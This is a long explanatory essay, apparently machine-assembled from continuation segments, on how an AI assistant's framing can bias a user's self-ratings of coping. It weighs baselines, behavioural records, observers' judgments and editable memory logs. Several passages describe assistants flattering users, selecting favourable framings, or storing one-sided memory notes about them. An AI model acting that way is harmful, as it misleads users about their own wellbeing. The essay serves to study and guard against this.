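Skipped prompts follow patterns. *Never miss a beep* (Reiter and Schoedel, 2023) describes a study that sent 26,750 prompts to 592 people in Germany while an app recorded how and where they used their phones. The researchers could predict who would miss a prompt, mainly from how often the person had answered before and, to a lesser extent, from whether they were at home or at work. The researchers can't know how people felt when they didn't answer.

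Skipped ratings can distort a comparison between two versions of an assistant. If nurses with the hard-shift version have more bad weeks and skip more ratings in those weeks, the framing gap between their remaining ratings and those from the good-shift version will seem to shrink. A developer could then mistake the effect of missing answers for protection.

Asking for a break makes this worse, because the people who rely on the assistant most lose the most by stopping. One student in the study by Oh and colleagues said she wouldn't have joined if she had had a coding assignment that week. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, but of the 306 assigned to the two-week break, only 214 (70%) both kept to it and completed the final survey. So a monthly rating that requires a break would tend to leave out the people whose self-reports the assistant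 has had the most chance to influence.

People who stop using an assistant can drop out of the data as well. In *Living with AI Companions*, 108 of the 439 Character.AI users who returned to the study after about a year no longer used chatbots. A developer that sends its form only to current users would miss them.

The nurse should therefore make the rating even if she didn't manage the break, and note whether she did. If she misses a rating, she can write "skipped" and a reason, such as "too tired", as soon as she remembers. Researchers can check whether people who skip ratings had lower baselines than people who answer, though this won't show how they felt on the day they skipped.

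### Old answers after new ones

A user who sees last month's 7 before giving a new rating will probably start from 7 and adjust. An earlier number can have a large effect even when people know it is random. In an experiment, BIT asked people whether the number of babies born each day in the United States was above or below either 100 or 50,000, and then asked them to estimate it. Among those without AI help, the higher number raised the median estimate by about 24,000. (The right answer is about 9,900.) The effect on the nurse's rating should be weaker because she knows much more about her own life than most people know about birth rates. But she also has better reason to trust her own earlier answer than a random number, which could make the effect stronger.

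Showing a user her previous rating before asking for a new one reminds her how she used the scale, so a 7 in June is more likely to mean what it meant in May. But if the assistant's framing raised the May rating, showing it to her carries that influence into June, and a series of 7s could hide a slow decline. Having her rate the same few vignettes each time would show whether her use of the scale has changed, without revealing her previous rating to her.

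As with the January baseline, if she looks at her old answer only after giving the new rating, it won't affect that rating. But she may still remember this month's comparison when she rates herself next month. Stone and colleagues suggest removing feedback where it is likely to cause reactivity, so she might look back only every three months.

### How much timing helps

The timing of a rating mostly affects which facts come to mind. If the user rates herself before the day's first conversation, the latest reminder is less recent, and if she is asked about today, she has fewer memories to choose from. Months of reminders still affect her rating, as do changes in her standards and in how she remembers January, because two days without the assistant are unlikely to undo those changes.

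Whoever chooses when a rating takes place can alter the result. A developer could send the form after conversations that went well, and the nurse could wait for a good day. She can prevent both by writing the rating dates in her calendar in January.

Even at 20 seconds each, 900 prompts would take her five hours, and they would interrupt her at work and at dinner. Weekly ratings would take about ten minutes in all. The monthly schedule takes only two minutes of rating, but it requires her to go twelve days without the assistant, possibly including days when she badly wants to talk to it. She should feel free to end a break early and write down that she did.

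## Checking self-ratings against behaviour and performance

If the nurse says in June that she is coping well and sleeping better than in January, she can check the claim about sleep against a sleep tracker. The tracker's figures don't depend on her memory of January or on what she now means by "better". She could also use other records, such as how long a task takes her, how she does on a test without help, what she spends, how often she sees friends, and which of her goals she has completed. None of these requires her to describe herself, so an assistant can't change them merely by affecting which shifts she remembers.

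### METR's early-2025 trial

The best-known case of people's beliefs contradicting their records comes from programming. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI tools made skilled developers faster. They ran the trial at METR, an organisation that studies what AI systems can do.

Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The tasks took about two hours on average. The developers predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly decided whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and versions of Anthropic's Claude from that time.

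The researchers calculated the effect of AI like this:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The developers predicted that AI would reduce the time their tasks took by 24%, and after the trial they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. Measurements showed that tasks took 19% longer with AI.

The 19% is an estimate, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The raw averages gave 34%, but the researchers corrected for the tasks with AI, which happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions.

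The trial relied partly on self-report, because the developers reported their own working times. But on tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% according to the recordings and 24% according to the developers' reports. The developers were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer. They misjudged what difference AI had made, which required them to imagine doing the same task without it.

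The nurse has to imagine something similar whenever she says the assistant helps her. She would probably do better to write down when she went to bed and woke up, and do the subtraction later, than to estimate how much her sleep has improved.

### Overestimating AI without any framing

The trial shows a gap between what the developers believed and what was measured, but it doesn't show that an assistant's framing caused it, because the trial didn't vary how the AI described their progress. The developers were already too optimistic before they started, and 88 outside experts in economics and machine learning, who had only read about the trial, expected even larger time savings of 38% to 39%.

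People also overestimate how much AI helps with very small tasks. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 people, using tasks such as adding 27 and 56. One group predicted that AI would save an average of 55.7 seconds per task. When other people did the tasks, AI saved 7.5 seconds, which could have been due to chance. The predictions for working alone were about right, but tasks with AI took 86 seconds instead of the predicted 43. Writing the request took more than half of that time, and people may forget to count it.

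Using AI didn't correct the mistake. In another of the three studies, some people did two tasks with AI and others did them alone. Easy tasks took about ten seconds longer with AI, but the people who had used it were afterwards more inclined to think it was faster for such tasks. They chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% in the other group.

### Why the trial was hard to repeat

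METR (2026) followed up the slowdown found in early 2025 with a larger trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, and published the results in February 2026. The estimated change in task time with AI was −18% for ten developers from the first trial (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for 47 new recruits (interval −15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, but METR believes that AI was probably speeding developers up by then, and by more than these estimates.

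The main problem was selection. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most, and this will get worse as the tools improve. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

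In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much they gained from AI. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. METR had expected the answers about speed to be higher, because people with AI also take on quick, less important jobs, such as building an attractive dashboard for their data.

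METR considers averages like these plausible but suspects that some answers are too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. METR got replies from only about 2% of the people it emailed, so the respondents may have been unusual. The survey can't show how large the gap between believed and measured gains is now, because nobody measured the respondents' work with and without AI.

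### Feeling that one has learned

Learning is easier to check than productivity, because a teacher can take the AI away and set a test. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Some practised maths with a program much like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest with only their books and notes. Students with the ordinary version did 48% better than the book group in practice but 17% worse on an exam without AI. Those with the hint version did 127% better than the book group in practice and about the same on the exam.

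The students' impressions didn't match these results. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) reports that students with the ordinary version thought they had learned as much as the book group, and students with the hint version thought they had done better.

Other students have judged AI's effect on them quite accurately. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They let a randomly chosen group use AI, then tested everyone without it. Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher straight away and 3.9 points higher a week later. On average, they guessed that AI had raised their second score by 3.0 points. Students without access guessed that it would have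 raised theirs by 25.5.

Both groups underestimated their scores, guessing that they had answered 37% to 38% of the questions correctly when they had answered 51%. The students with access judged AI's effect well but their own scores badly. METR's developers, by contrast, estimated task times fairly well but misjudged AI's effect. Researchers therefore can't correct people's beliefs about AI with a standard downward adjustment.

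AI doesn't always make people overconfident. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question test. They underestimated themselves by an average of 0.93 questions if they had worked without AI and 0.53 if they had used it, but the groups did not differ significantly. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), however, describes research in which people solved logic problems like those in the American law-school admission test. AI raised their scores by about 3 points, but they overestimated those scores by about 4.

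Confidence is harder to compare with performance when the two are measured on different scales. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) studied 85 students and recent graduates who each used one of four chatbots to learn a concept and solve a puzzle. Those with a standard chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5, while a researcher marked it at 1.90 out of 3. The paper calls this overconfidence, but the two scores can't be compared directly. The puzzle results are more informative. These participants averaged only 1.40 out of 4, significantly less than those whose chatbot gave guided hints.

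### Good work with AI, weaker work without it

Performance can mislead as much as a self-rating if the assistant helped produce it. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, students who had AI do the work for them wrote first essays that were 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without access. A week later, when they wrote without AI, their essays were no better than the other group's. Few students used AI this way, and they had chosen to do so, so the comparison is only suggestive. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students randomly given earlier access to AI support got higher marks on their mathematical proof homework but showed no detectable advantage on the exam.

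*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a 2026 review, covers several similar experiments. In one, software engineers who learned to use a new code library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz than those who learned without it, and they hadn't finished significantly faster.

To check whether she has become better at difficult conversations with her manager, the nurse could write an email without the assistant every couple of months and compare it with one from before January. She can't judge this from the polished emails she wrote with the assistant.

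### What behaviour can miss

The developers in METR's trial may have misjudged how AI affected their speed and still had good reason to like the tools. Some said that working with AI took less effort, although others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. If someone says "AI helps me" because the work is less tiring, measuring their speed can't show that they are mistaken.

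The nurse's records could mislead her in both directions:

| Measure | Could look better while she copes worse | Could look worse while she copes better |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken to write up a shift | She leaves things out | She looks after more complicated patients |
| A test done alone | She gives up her evenings to study | She stops studying so much |
| Hours of sleep | She goes straight to bed, exhausted | She stays up with her children |
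| Spending | She is too tired to go out | She pays for a retraining course |
| Contact with friends | She rings them in distress | She no longer needs to ring every night |
| Goals completed | She sets easier ones | She sets harder ones |

In the three-week experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, the flattering AI lowered people's satisfaction with their social lives but not the time they reported spending with others. The researchers conclude that people's perception changed but their behaviour did not.

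Participants' lower satisfaction could be accurate even though the time they spent with others didn't change, because people can spend the same number of evenings with friends and enjoy them less. The unchanged time would show that participants were wrong only if they had claimed to see less of other people.

Some evidence suggests that the loss might be real. In a separate experiment, people who had just discussed a problem with the flattering AI expected to need more effort to make someone close to them understand it, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough. They might therefore confide less during the same dinner, which a count of hours would not show.

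But after three weeks, users of the flattering AI felt about as well understood by other people as users of the neutral one did, which would be surprising if their friendships had become worse. The comparison with the AI may instead have lowered their later ratings. Asking users right after they saw a friend, and asking what they talked about, would help distinguish these possibilities. The time figure also came from a survey, so using it as a check only compares one self-report with another.

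### When the assistant changes the behaviour

An assistant can affect what people do as well as what they say. When Zhao and colleagues had ChatGPT users give up AI for two weeks, the users saw more people, but their working hours didn't detectably change. A researcher who tracked only working hours would have missed the change in the users' social lives.

The assistant's framing could also change the nurse's behaviour. If the good-shift version convinces her that she is coping, she may volunteer for extra shifts, and the extra shifts on the rota will then look like evidence that she is.

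### When the number becomes a target

Once people try to improve a number, it may stop measuring what they cared about. Becker and colleagues avoided counting lines of code because AI can write the same program at greater length. In their trial, developers wrote 47% more code with AI for each hour they had expected a task to take, although this difference could be due to chance. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, describes data on 22,000 developers whose individual gains lasted. Over the same period, code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than those gains.

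Speed is also a poor target for learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), based on millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they gained from them.

If the nurse's AI assistant congratulates her whenever her recorded medication errors fall, she may become more careful, but she may also become slower to report near misses. Either change would improve her record.

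### Who picks the measure

Choosing what to count is another form of framing. The good-shift version might suggest that the nurse count thank-you cards from patients, while the hard-shift version might suggest nights with less than six hours of sleep. Both counts would be accurate. The choice can matter a lot. In METR's survey, the same people reported a threefold gain in speed but a much smaller gain in value.

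The nurse should therefore choose her measures in January, before she discusses them with the assistant, and write them on the same page as her goals. Two or three are better than one, especially if cheating on one would not easily improve the others. She could count her hours of sleep, the evenings she reads to her children and her sick days, and include at least one measure she would expect to get worse if the job were wearing her out.

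### Protection, privacy and the cost of working alone

Behavioural records mainly protect the user against faulty memory, the tendency to rely on whatever comes to mind first, and the wish to please the assistant. They also help if her standards have changed, as long as the measure is a simple count. The assistant can still influence what she does and how she reads the result, for example by calling six hours of sleep "solid for a shift worker". As with the January baseline, she should write down her June rating before she looks at the records.

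The nurse can skew the tracker's record by wearing it only on good nights. Its maker can change how the software detects sleep, which could look like a change in her sleep. She can't easily alter the record of her sick days, because the hospital keeps it.

These records reveal more than a rating from 0 to 10 does. Bank statements can show that she is paying for therapy, and phone logs also reveal information about her friends, who haven't agreed to take part. For most purposes, she can write down a weekly total and leave the details in the original records. Connecting the tracker to the assistant would save her some effort, but the assistant could then select her best nights, just as it selects her best shifts.

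Working without AI can also be a burden. One developer told METR that they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. In METR's later survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month.

The nurse could test the assistant's effect more directly by tossing a coin after each shift to decide whether to talk to it, then comparing how she sleeps on the two sets of nights. This would estimate how a conversation affects that night's sleep, but not the effect of six months of conversations. She would also have to go without the assistant's company on about half of her evenings.

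A test without the assistant takes less effort, but the user should test a skill she will need when the assistant isn't available. If she has to calm a frightened patient while her phone is in a locker, her ability to do that unaided matters much more than whether she can write a rota-swap email alone.

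## Checking self-ratings against other people's judgments

Sleep records and sick days can't show whether the nurse has become short with patients or quiet at dinner, but her colleagues and partner may notice. Their opinions are more useful for some of her self-ratings than for others.

### What other people can see

In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire proposed the self-other knowledge asymmetry model, which sorts traits by how easily others can observe them and how desirable or undesirable they are. She predicted that people would judge themselves best on traits that are hard to observe, such as anxiety, while others would judge them better on highly desirable or undesirable traits, such as intelligence, because people find it hard to be objective about themselves when the answer matters so much to them.

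To test the model, Vazire had 165 people rate themselves and be rated by friends and strangers. *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2010) describes the tasks she used to measure what the participants were really like: an IQ test, a group discussion with no appointed leader, and a two-minute speech, in front of stern experimenters, about what they liked and disliked about their bodies. Participants were the best judges of their own anxiety, while friends were the best judges of the participants' intelligence and creativity. Strangers could judge participants' extraversion about as well as anyone.

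Vazire says in *Knowing Others and Being Known* that some people rated their own intelligence too high and others too low, so their ratings had almost no relationship to their real ability. Vanity doesn't explain this pattern. Friends' ratings were often higher than people's self-ratings, but friends gave the highest ratings to the most able people.

Later results fit the model less well. Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018), in *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, tested 448 Austrian pupils on six abilities, and had each pupil and two classmates estimate the same abilities. These are the correlations between the estimates and the test scores:

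| Ability | Self, age 14 | Classmates, age 14 | Self, age 18 | Classmates, age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Numerical | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Spatial | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Creative | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Managing one's own emotions | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Managing other people's emotions | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

Classmates judged poorly how well someone managed their own emotions, as the researchers had predicted. But they also judged poorly how well someone handled other people's emotions, which should be easier to see, and they were no better than the pupils themselves at judging creativity. The comparison favoured self-ratings, because pupils estimated each of their own abilities right after the relevant test but rated their classmates at the end of the session. The emotional tests also asked pupils to pick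 the best response to a written situation, so they may not reflect what classmates see every day.

A colleague can probably judge the nurse's patience on shift, which is both visible and desirable. The Austrian results are a reason for caution, but the evidence from workplaces is better. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010), a meta-analysis covering 44,178 people, found that other people's personality ratings predicted job performance substantially better than self-ratings did.

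The same colleague can't tell whether the work still means anything to the nurse. "How is she coping?" mixes what a colleague can observe with what the nurse feels, so it would be better to ask the colleague about the nurse's patience and the nurse herself about dread and meaning. This limits the safeguard, because colleagues can correct the assistant if it keeps telling her she is patient and brave, but hardly anyone else is in a position to notice if it changes how meaningful she finds her job.

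### How closely people agree

Connelly and Ones also calculated how closely self-ratings match other people's ratings. For emotional stability, which is mostly internal, the average correlation was 0.43 with relatives, 0.33 with friends and 0.14 with work colleagues. For extraversion, the figures were 0.48, 0.40 and 0.24. Being close to someone mattered more than seeing them often. Spouses agreed with people's self-ratings more than parents did, perhaps because parents see their children through "rose-colored glasses" or remember them as they used to be.

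Couples agree to a similar extent on other inner states. *Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?* reports correlations between 0.42 and 0.55 for most measures of loneliness, and *The Self-esteem Stability Scale (SESS) for Cross-Sectional Direct Assessment of Self-esteem Stability* reports 0.42 for self-esteem.

Correlations of this size allow for a lot of disagreement. Suppose nurses and their partners both rate the nurses' coping from 0 to 10, and the two sets of ratings have the same average, a standard deviation of 2 points each and a correlation of 0.43. The differences between the two ratings then have a standard deviation of 2 × √(2 × (1 − 0.43)), or about 2.1 points. If the differences follow a bell curve, about a third of couples will disagree by two points or more, even if none of them has used an assistant.

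Averages are more informative. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, a meta-analysis of 152 samples, found that on average, people rated themselves no higher or lower than people who knew them did. Only strangers rated them noticeably more harshly. If users of one assistant rated themselves well above how their friends rated them, and comparable people who didn't use it did not, its developer would need to explain the difference.

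Asking several people also helps, because each has an idiosyncratic view. If two raters' scores correlate at r, the average of k raters has a reliability of kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r). Connelly and Ones give 0.45 as the best case for a single rater, so it takes five raters to pass 0.80. With a more typical 0.30, it takes ten. Few people could find ten raters, but for the nurse, three would raise the reliability from 0.45 to 0.71.

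### Three months with a coaching chatbot

The closest evidence on AI comes from a trial that predates ChatGPT, *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021). A chatbot on participants' phones coached 1,523 people for three months toward a change they had chosen, such as becoming more outgoing. Those who wanted to increase a trait reported a change of 0.52 standard deviations, while their friends, relatives and partners reported 0.35. Those who wanted to decrease a trait reported 0.58, while observers reported 0.22, which was not statistically significant.

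So observers confirmed some of the change but saw less of it than users reported. Users may have exaggerated, or they may have changed in ways that others can't see, such as feeling less anxious. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* (Olaru, Stieger and colleagues, 2022) examined narrower traits in the same data. People who wanted to become more extraverted reported a large increase in sociability (0.89) but no significant change in assertiveness. Their observers reported no significant change in sociability but an increase in assertiveness of 0.40 by three months after the coaching ended.

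Sociability is easy to see, so it's odd that only the users noticed a change. They may have been describing the goal they had spent three months working on, or they may have been more sociable with people other than their observers. We can't tell which from the data, because only 36% of those who started completed the questionnaire at the end of the coaching, and participants recruited the observers themselves. Of the 110 people in the extraversion group, 76 had observer ratings at that point and 54 had them three months later. Some observers may also have known what change the participant wanted.

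### What therapists miss

Training doesn't necessarily make someone a better outside judge. *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-iv feedback* describes a study in which therapists predicted that 3 of 550 patients would get worse during treatment, and 40 did. *Attitudes of Austrian Psychotherapists Towards Process and Outcome Monitoring* cites a finding that 70% of such deteriorations went undocumented. Therapists depend largely on what patients tell them and have reason to hope the treatment is working.

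Some services therefore monitor outcomes. Patients fill in a short questionnaire before or after each session, and the therapist sees the results and can change course if the patient isn't improving. *Negative effects in psychotherapy* cites evidence that monitoring can reduce the share of patients who get worse from 23.2% to 15.2%, and to 8.5% if therapists also get tools for responding. *Implementation of a routine outcome monitoring and feedback system for psychotherapy* cites a meta-analysis that found more modest benefits, with a small improvement in symptoms and 20% less dropout. According to *Improving Outpatient Psychotherapy for Adults With Major Depressive and Anxiety Disorders*, many of the studies are poor, and some used outcome measures that weren't independent of the monitoring.

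These regular questionnaires are self-reports, and they caught problems that an experienced observer had missed. But they wouldn't show that a patient's answers had improved only because her standards had changed. The nurse needs both her own regular ratings and someone else's opinion, because each can miss problems that the other catches.

### How an outside judge loses independence

The nurse's partner may have heard about "setting boundaries" every evening since March. If he now says she has become good at it, he is partly repeating the assistant's account, which reached him through her. Their ratings will agree, but this would be misleading here, even though agreement usually suggests that both ratings are accurate. Asking more people doesn't help if she has told them all the same story, because averaging removes only the errors that raters don't share.

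The user's husband may also use the same assistant. If he asks it how to support her when she is tired after night shifts, he may pick up its way of describing her. A separate account wouldn't contain her conversations, but the same model may still give both of them the same interpretations.

The people a user asks to assess her have a stake in the answer. Her partner may worry about losing her salary if she retrains, or resent the hours she spends talking to the assistant. She also chooses whom to ask, and may choose the friend who always agrees with her.

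The people who know her inner life best have also heard the most about it from her. A colleague who rarely talks with her about her feelings is more independent but knows less. She could choose one person of each kind and start with a question about what they have seen, such as "When did you last see me lose patience?", before asking for a rating. They should answer before she tells them her own rating. A rating from each of them in January would help too, because otherwise they have to remember how she was then, and their memories are no more reliable than hers.

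Heavy use could also weaken the relationships that this check depends on. People in one trial felt less satisfied with their social lives after three weeks with a flattering AI, and people in another saw more of others when they gave up AI for two weeks. If the nurse starts telling the assistant what she used to tell her partner, he may know little more about her feelings than a colleague does. No one seems to have studied whether this happens. *This Examined Life* (Tenney, Vazire and Mehl, 2013) found that people whose beliefs about their behaviour matched audio recordings of their daily lives had better relationships, according to those who knew them. The study was correlational, but it suggests that people with poor relationships may need an outside opinion most and have the hardest time getting a good one.

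### She says thriving, he says withdrawn

In June the nurse says that she is thriving, and her partner says that she has withdrawn. There are at least five possible explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| She is doing well at work and has nothing left at home | Colleagues find her patient and cheerful, but she has read to the children on only seven evenings |
| She is getting worse, and the assistant's framing keeps her from seeing it | Her sister and colleagues also find her withdrawn, and she sleeps worse than in January |
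| She has pulled away from him in particular | She sees her friends as often as before, and tells them or the assistant what she used to tell him |
| She needs less comforting than she did | She sleeps well and enjoys her days off, and in January they mostly talked about her bad shifts |
| He has changed, or wants her to leave the job | Nobody else sees any withdrawal, and he has been low or worried about something himself |

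The nurse and her partner should begin by asking what each of them means. Vazire gives the example of Laura, who says she is shy while her friends say she isn't. Laura probably talks easily but worries about what people think of her, so she is describing her feelings while her friends are describing her behaviour. The nurse may mean that she now leads shifts with confidence, while her partner may mean that she no longer talks at dinner.

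If that doesn't resolve it, the most useful next step is probably to ask for her sister's opinion before her sister has heard either side. Her sister's view would help distinguish a general withdrawal from trouble between the two people involved. The sleep record and the kitchen calendar would then help show whether she is quiet because she is content or exhausted.

Her partner sees more withdrawal in her than she reports, which is the reverse of the usual pattern, so the partner's report deserves some weight and the difference is worth looking into. In *The Application of the Adult Self-Report and the Adult Behavior Checklist Form*, Chinese adults reported more anxiety, low mood, withdrawal and physical complaints in themselves than people who knew them saw in them. The average scores were 7.47 for self-ratings and 4.10 for ratings by others.

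But his opinion shouldn't decide the matter. Couples often disagree by this much, he can't see whether her work feels meaningful, and he has his own reasons for wanting a particular answer. If she just adopted his view, she would be replacing the assistant's influence with his. Each of them can still notice things the other misses. Vazire and Mehl, in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, found that people close to someone predicted that person's daily behaviour about as accurately as the person did, and that each rating added information to the other.

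### Consent, isolation and controlling partners

A colleague's observations on the ward don't depend on the nurse's standards, her memory of January, which shifts come to her mind or her wish to please the assistant. The colleague's judgment can therefore block four of the five routes from framing to report, but only to the extent that it relies on those observations rather than on what the nurse has said. The fifth route, a real change in the nurse's state, still affects the colleague's judgment, as it should. The colleague can also slant the answer, and may soften it if the nurse is going to read it.

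When a user asks a colleague to rate her, the loss of privacy is a bigger drawback than the time it takes. The colleague will learn that she has doubts about how she is coping, and may feel awkward about rating a friend. The two should agree beforehand on the questions and who will see the answers.

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature has sensible rules for involving another person, although it sends alerts and doesn't collect opinions. An adult can nominate someone for OpenAI to notify if the user may be in danger (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). The contact must accept the invitation within a week (Tarre, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Trusted Contact for adults*, 2026). The alert contains no chat content, and either person can end the arrangement at any time (heise, *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*).

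Checking self-ratings against another person's judgment can be dangerous for someone with a controlling partner. A partner who wants her to stop seeing friends or give up her job could use his rating to convince her that she can't judge her own life, and an app that asked for his opinion would give him an official way to do it. No app should choose who rates the user, contact a partner unless the user asks, or make any feature depend on a second person's rating. The user should be able to pick a friend, a doctor or a support worker instead, and to keep her partner from learning that she asked anyone.

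Some users have nobody suitable to ask. They may be new to a city, caring for a relative full time, or talking to an assistant because they are alone. A doctor or counsellor can give some outside judgment but will mostly hear the user's own account, so these users have to rely more on early records and measures of what they do.

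## Memory logs that users can read and edit

The nurse can read much of what her assistant has stored about her, whereas she can't look up what her partner remembers. If the assistant's memory log contains the entry "tends to doubt herself", she can correct or delete it. Editing the log changes the information the assistant uses to interpret her life, while baselines, separate forms and colleagues' opinions only give her something to compare with her self-reports.

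### How a remark becomes an entry

A language model knows nothing about a user when a conversation starts, so separate software has to supply the information. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, describe the main parts of such software, which works roughly like this:

1. Extraction. A model reads a conversation and writes short notes about the user.
2. Storage. The software saves the notes, and may merge them with older ones or rewrite them as a summary.
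3. Retrieval. When the user sends a new message, the software looks for stored notes that seem related to it.
4. Insertion. The software adds those notes to the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. The user normally sees only her own message.

Suppose that in March the nurse writes, "I checked the dose twice and still lay awake worrying about it." The extraction step records this as "tends to doubt herself". In June she asks for help with an application to lead a ward, without mentioning any doubts. The software retrieves the note, and the model replies that it's natural to doubt herself before such a big step, but that she has achieved a lot. If she answers, "I suppose I am doubting myself again", the software can extract that too, and the note now seems to have more support.

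The note is a fair reading of what she wrote, but it describes what she did one night as a habit and leaves out the second check, which someone else might have called careful. By June, the model may have no information showing that the note is three months old and based on a single remark. Meta (2026) advertises that its assistant Muse can act on details a person mentioned only once, which is useful for a food allergy but risky for a character trait.

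Memory software can also retrieve notes that have nothing to do with the user's question. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models with and without memory software. Even when a question was unrelated to anything the user had discussed before, the software still retrieved many notes. After adjusting for length, the models gave the notes more than twice as much attention as the question. Attention is the weight a model gives to each piece of text, and it is only a rough guide to what influences the answer. With memory, the models also did 26% to 61% worse on a score that penalises irrelevant personal references, repetition and sycophancy. Software that summarised users or built personality profiles of them tended to do more harm than a simple search of past conversations.

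### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined real memory entries from ChatGPT. Eighty regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, requested copies of their data and donated them. The data contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the users.

ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without an explicit request. The researchers identified requests by searching users' messages for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed some, but probably too few to change the overall finding.

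About half of the entries (52%) contained psychological information. Of these, 73% recorded something the user wanted or preferred, and only 14% recorded an emotion. Some were more intimate, like the nurse's entry, including one that described a user's fear of failure, particularly when making big career decisions.

Dash and colleagues conclude that 84% of the entries were directly grounded in what users had said. They measured this by how much the entries' wording overlapped with users' messages and earlier entries. The overlap was only 47% when they compared each entry with just the message that triggered it. Counting earlier entries as support is generous, because one questionable entry can then support the next.

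A language model also judged whether each entry followed from the conversation. It classified 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user's request for bands like Nirvana led to the entry "User likes Nirvana", which the model classified as weakly supported.

These results suggest that most entries were accurate, but an accurate entry can still favor one interpretation of the user. "Tends to doubt herself" and "checks her work carefully" could both reasonably be inferred from the nurse's message in March, but they would lead to different conversations in June. The data also come from ChatGPT's older memory, which kept a list of separate entries. The newer version writes a broader summary, which leaves more room for interpretation.

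### What users want and what they can control

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students, about ChatGPT's memory. Many misunderstood it. Some thought it lasted for only one conversation, and others thought their chats became part of the model's general knowledge. Participants wanted to decide what the assistant saved, to know which memories it had used in an answer, and to see and delete anything it had inferred about them. They worried mainly about privacy, but the same controls would help against framing. One participant had switched memory on but never opened the page for managing it, so better controls won't help everyone.

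Companies now offer some of what these users asked for. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers and correct it by highlighting a passage or typing a correction. Sources below an answer may show which past chats, files or saved memories contributed to it. But the summary can leave things out, and the sources may not include everything that shaped the answer. Some users can switch back to the older list of separate entries, and some plans keep earlier versions of saved memories. The nurse would probably find it easier to check how the assistant describes her with the list than with a summary, because she can question one entry at a time.

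In August 2026, Anthropic began showing users everything in Claude's memory, topic by topic, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude's memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that users can edit or delete any topic. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health. If a user allows it to, a notice appears each time it saves something sensitive. This is close to what the interviewees wanted, but the notice covers only sensitive subjects, and an entry such as "tends to doubt herself" might not count as one.

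Gemini users can add, edit and delete saved information on the "Personal context" page, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Meta AI also saves details about its users, and Meta shares them between accounts linked in its Accounts Center, so details saved in one app can be used in another.

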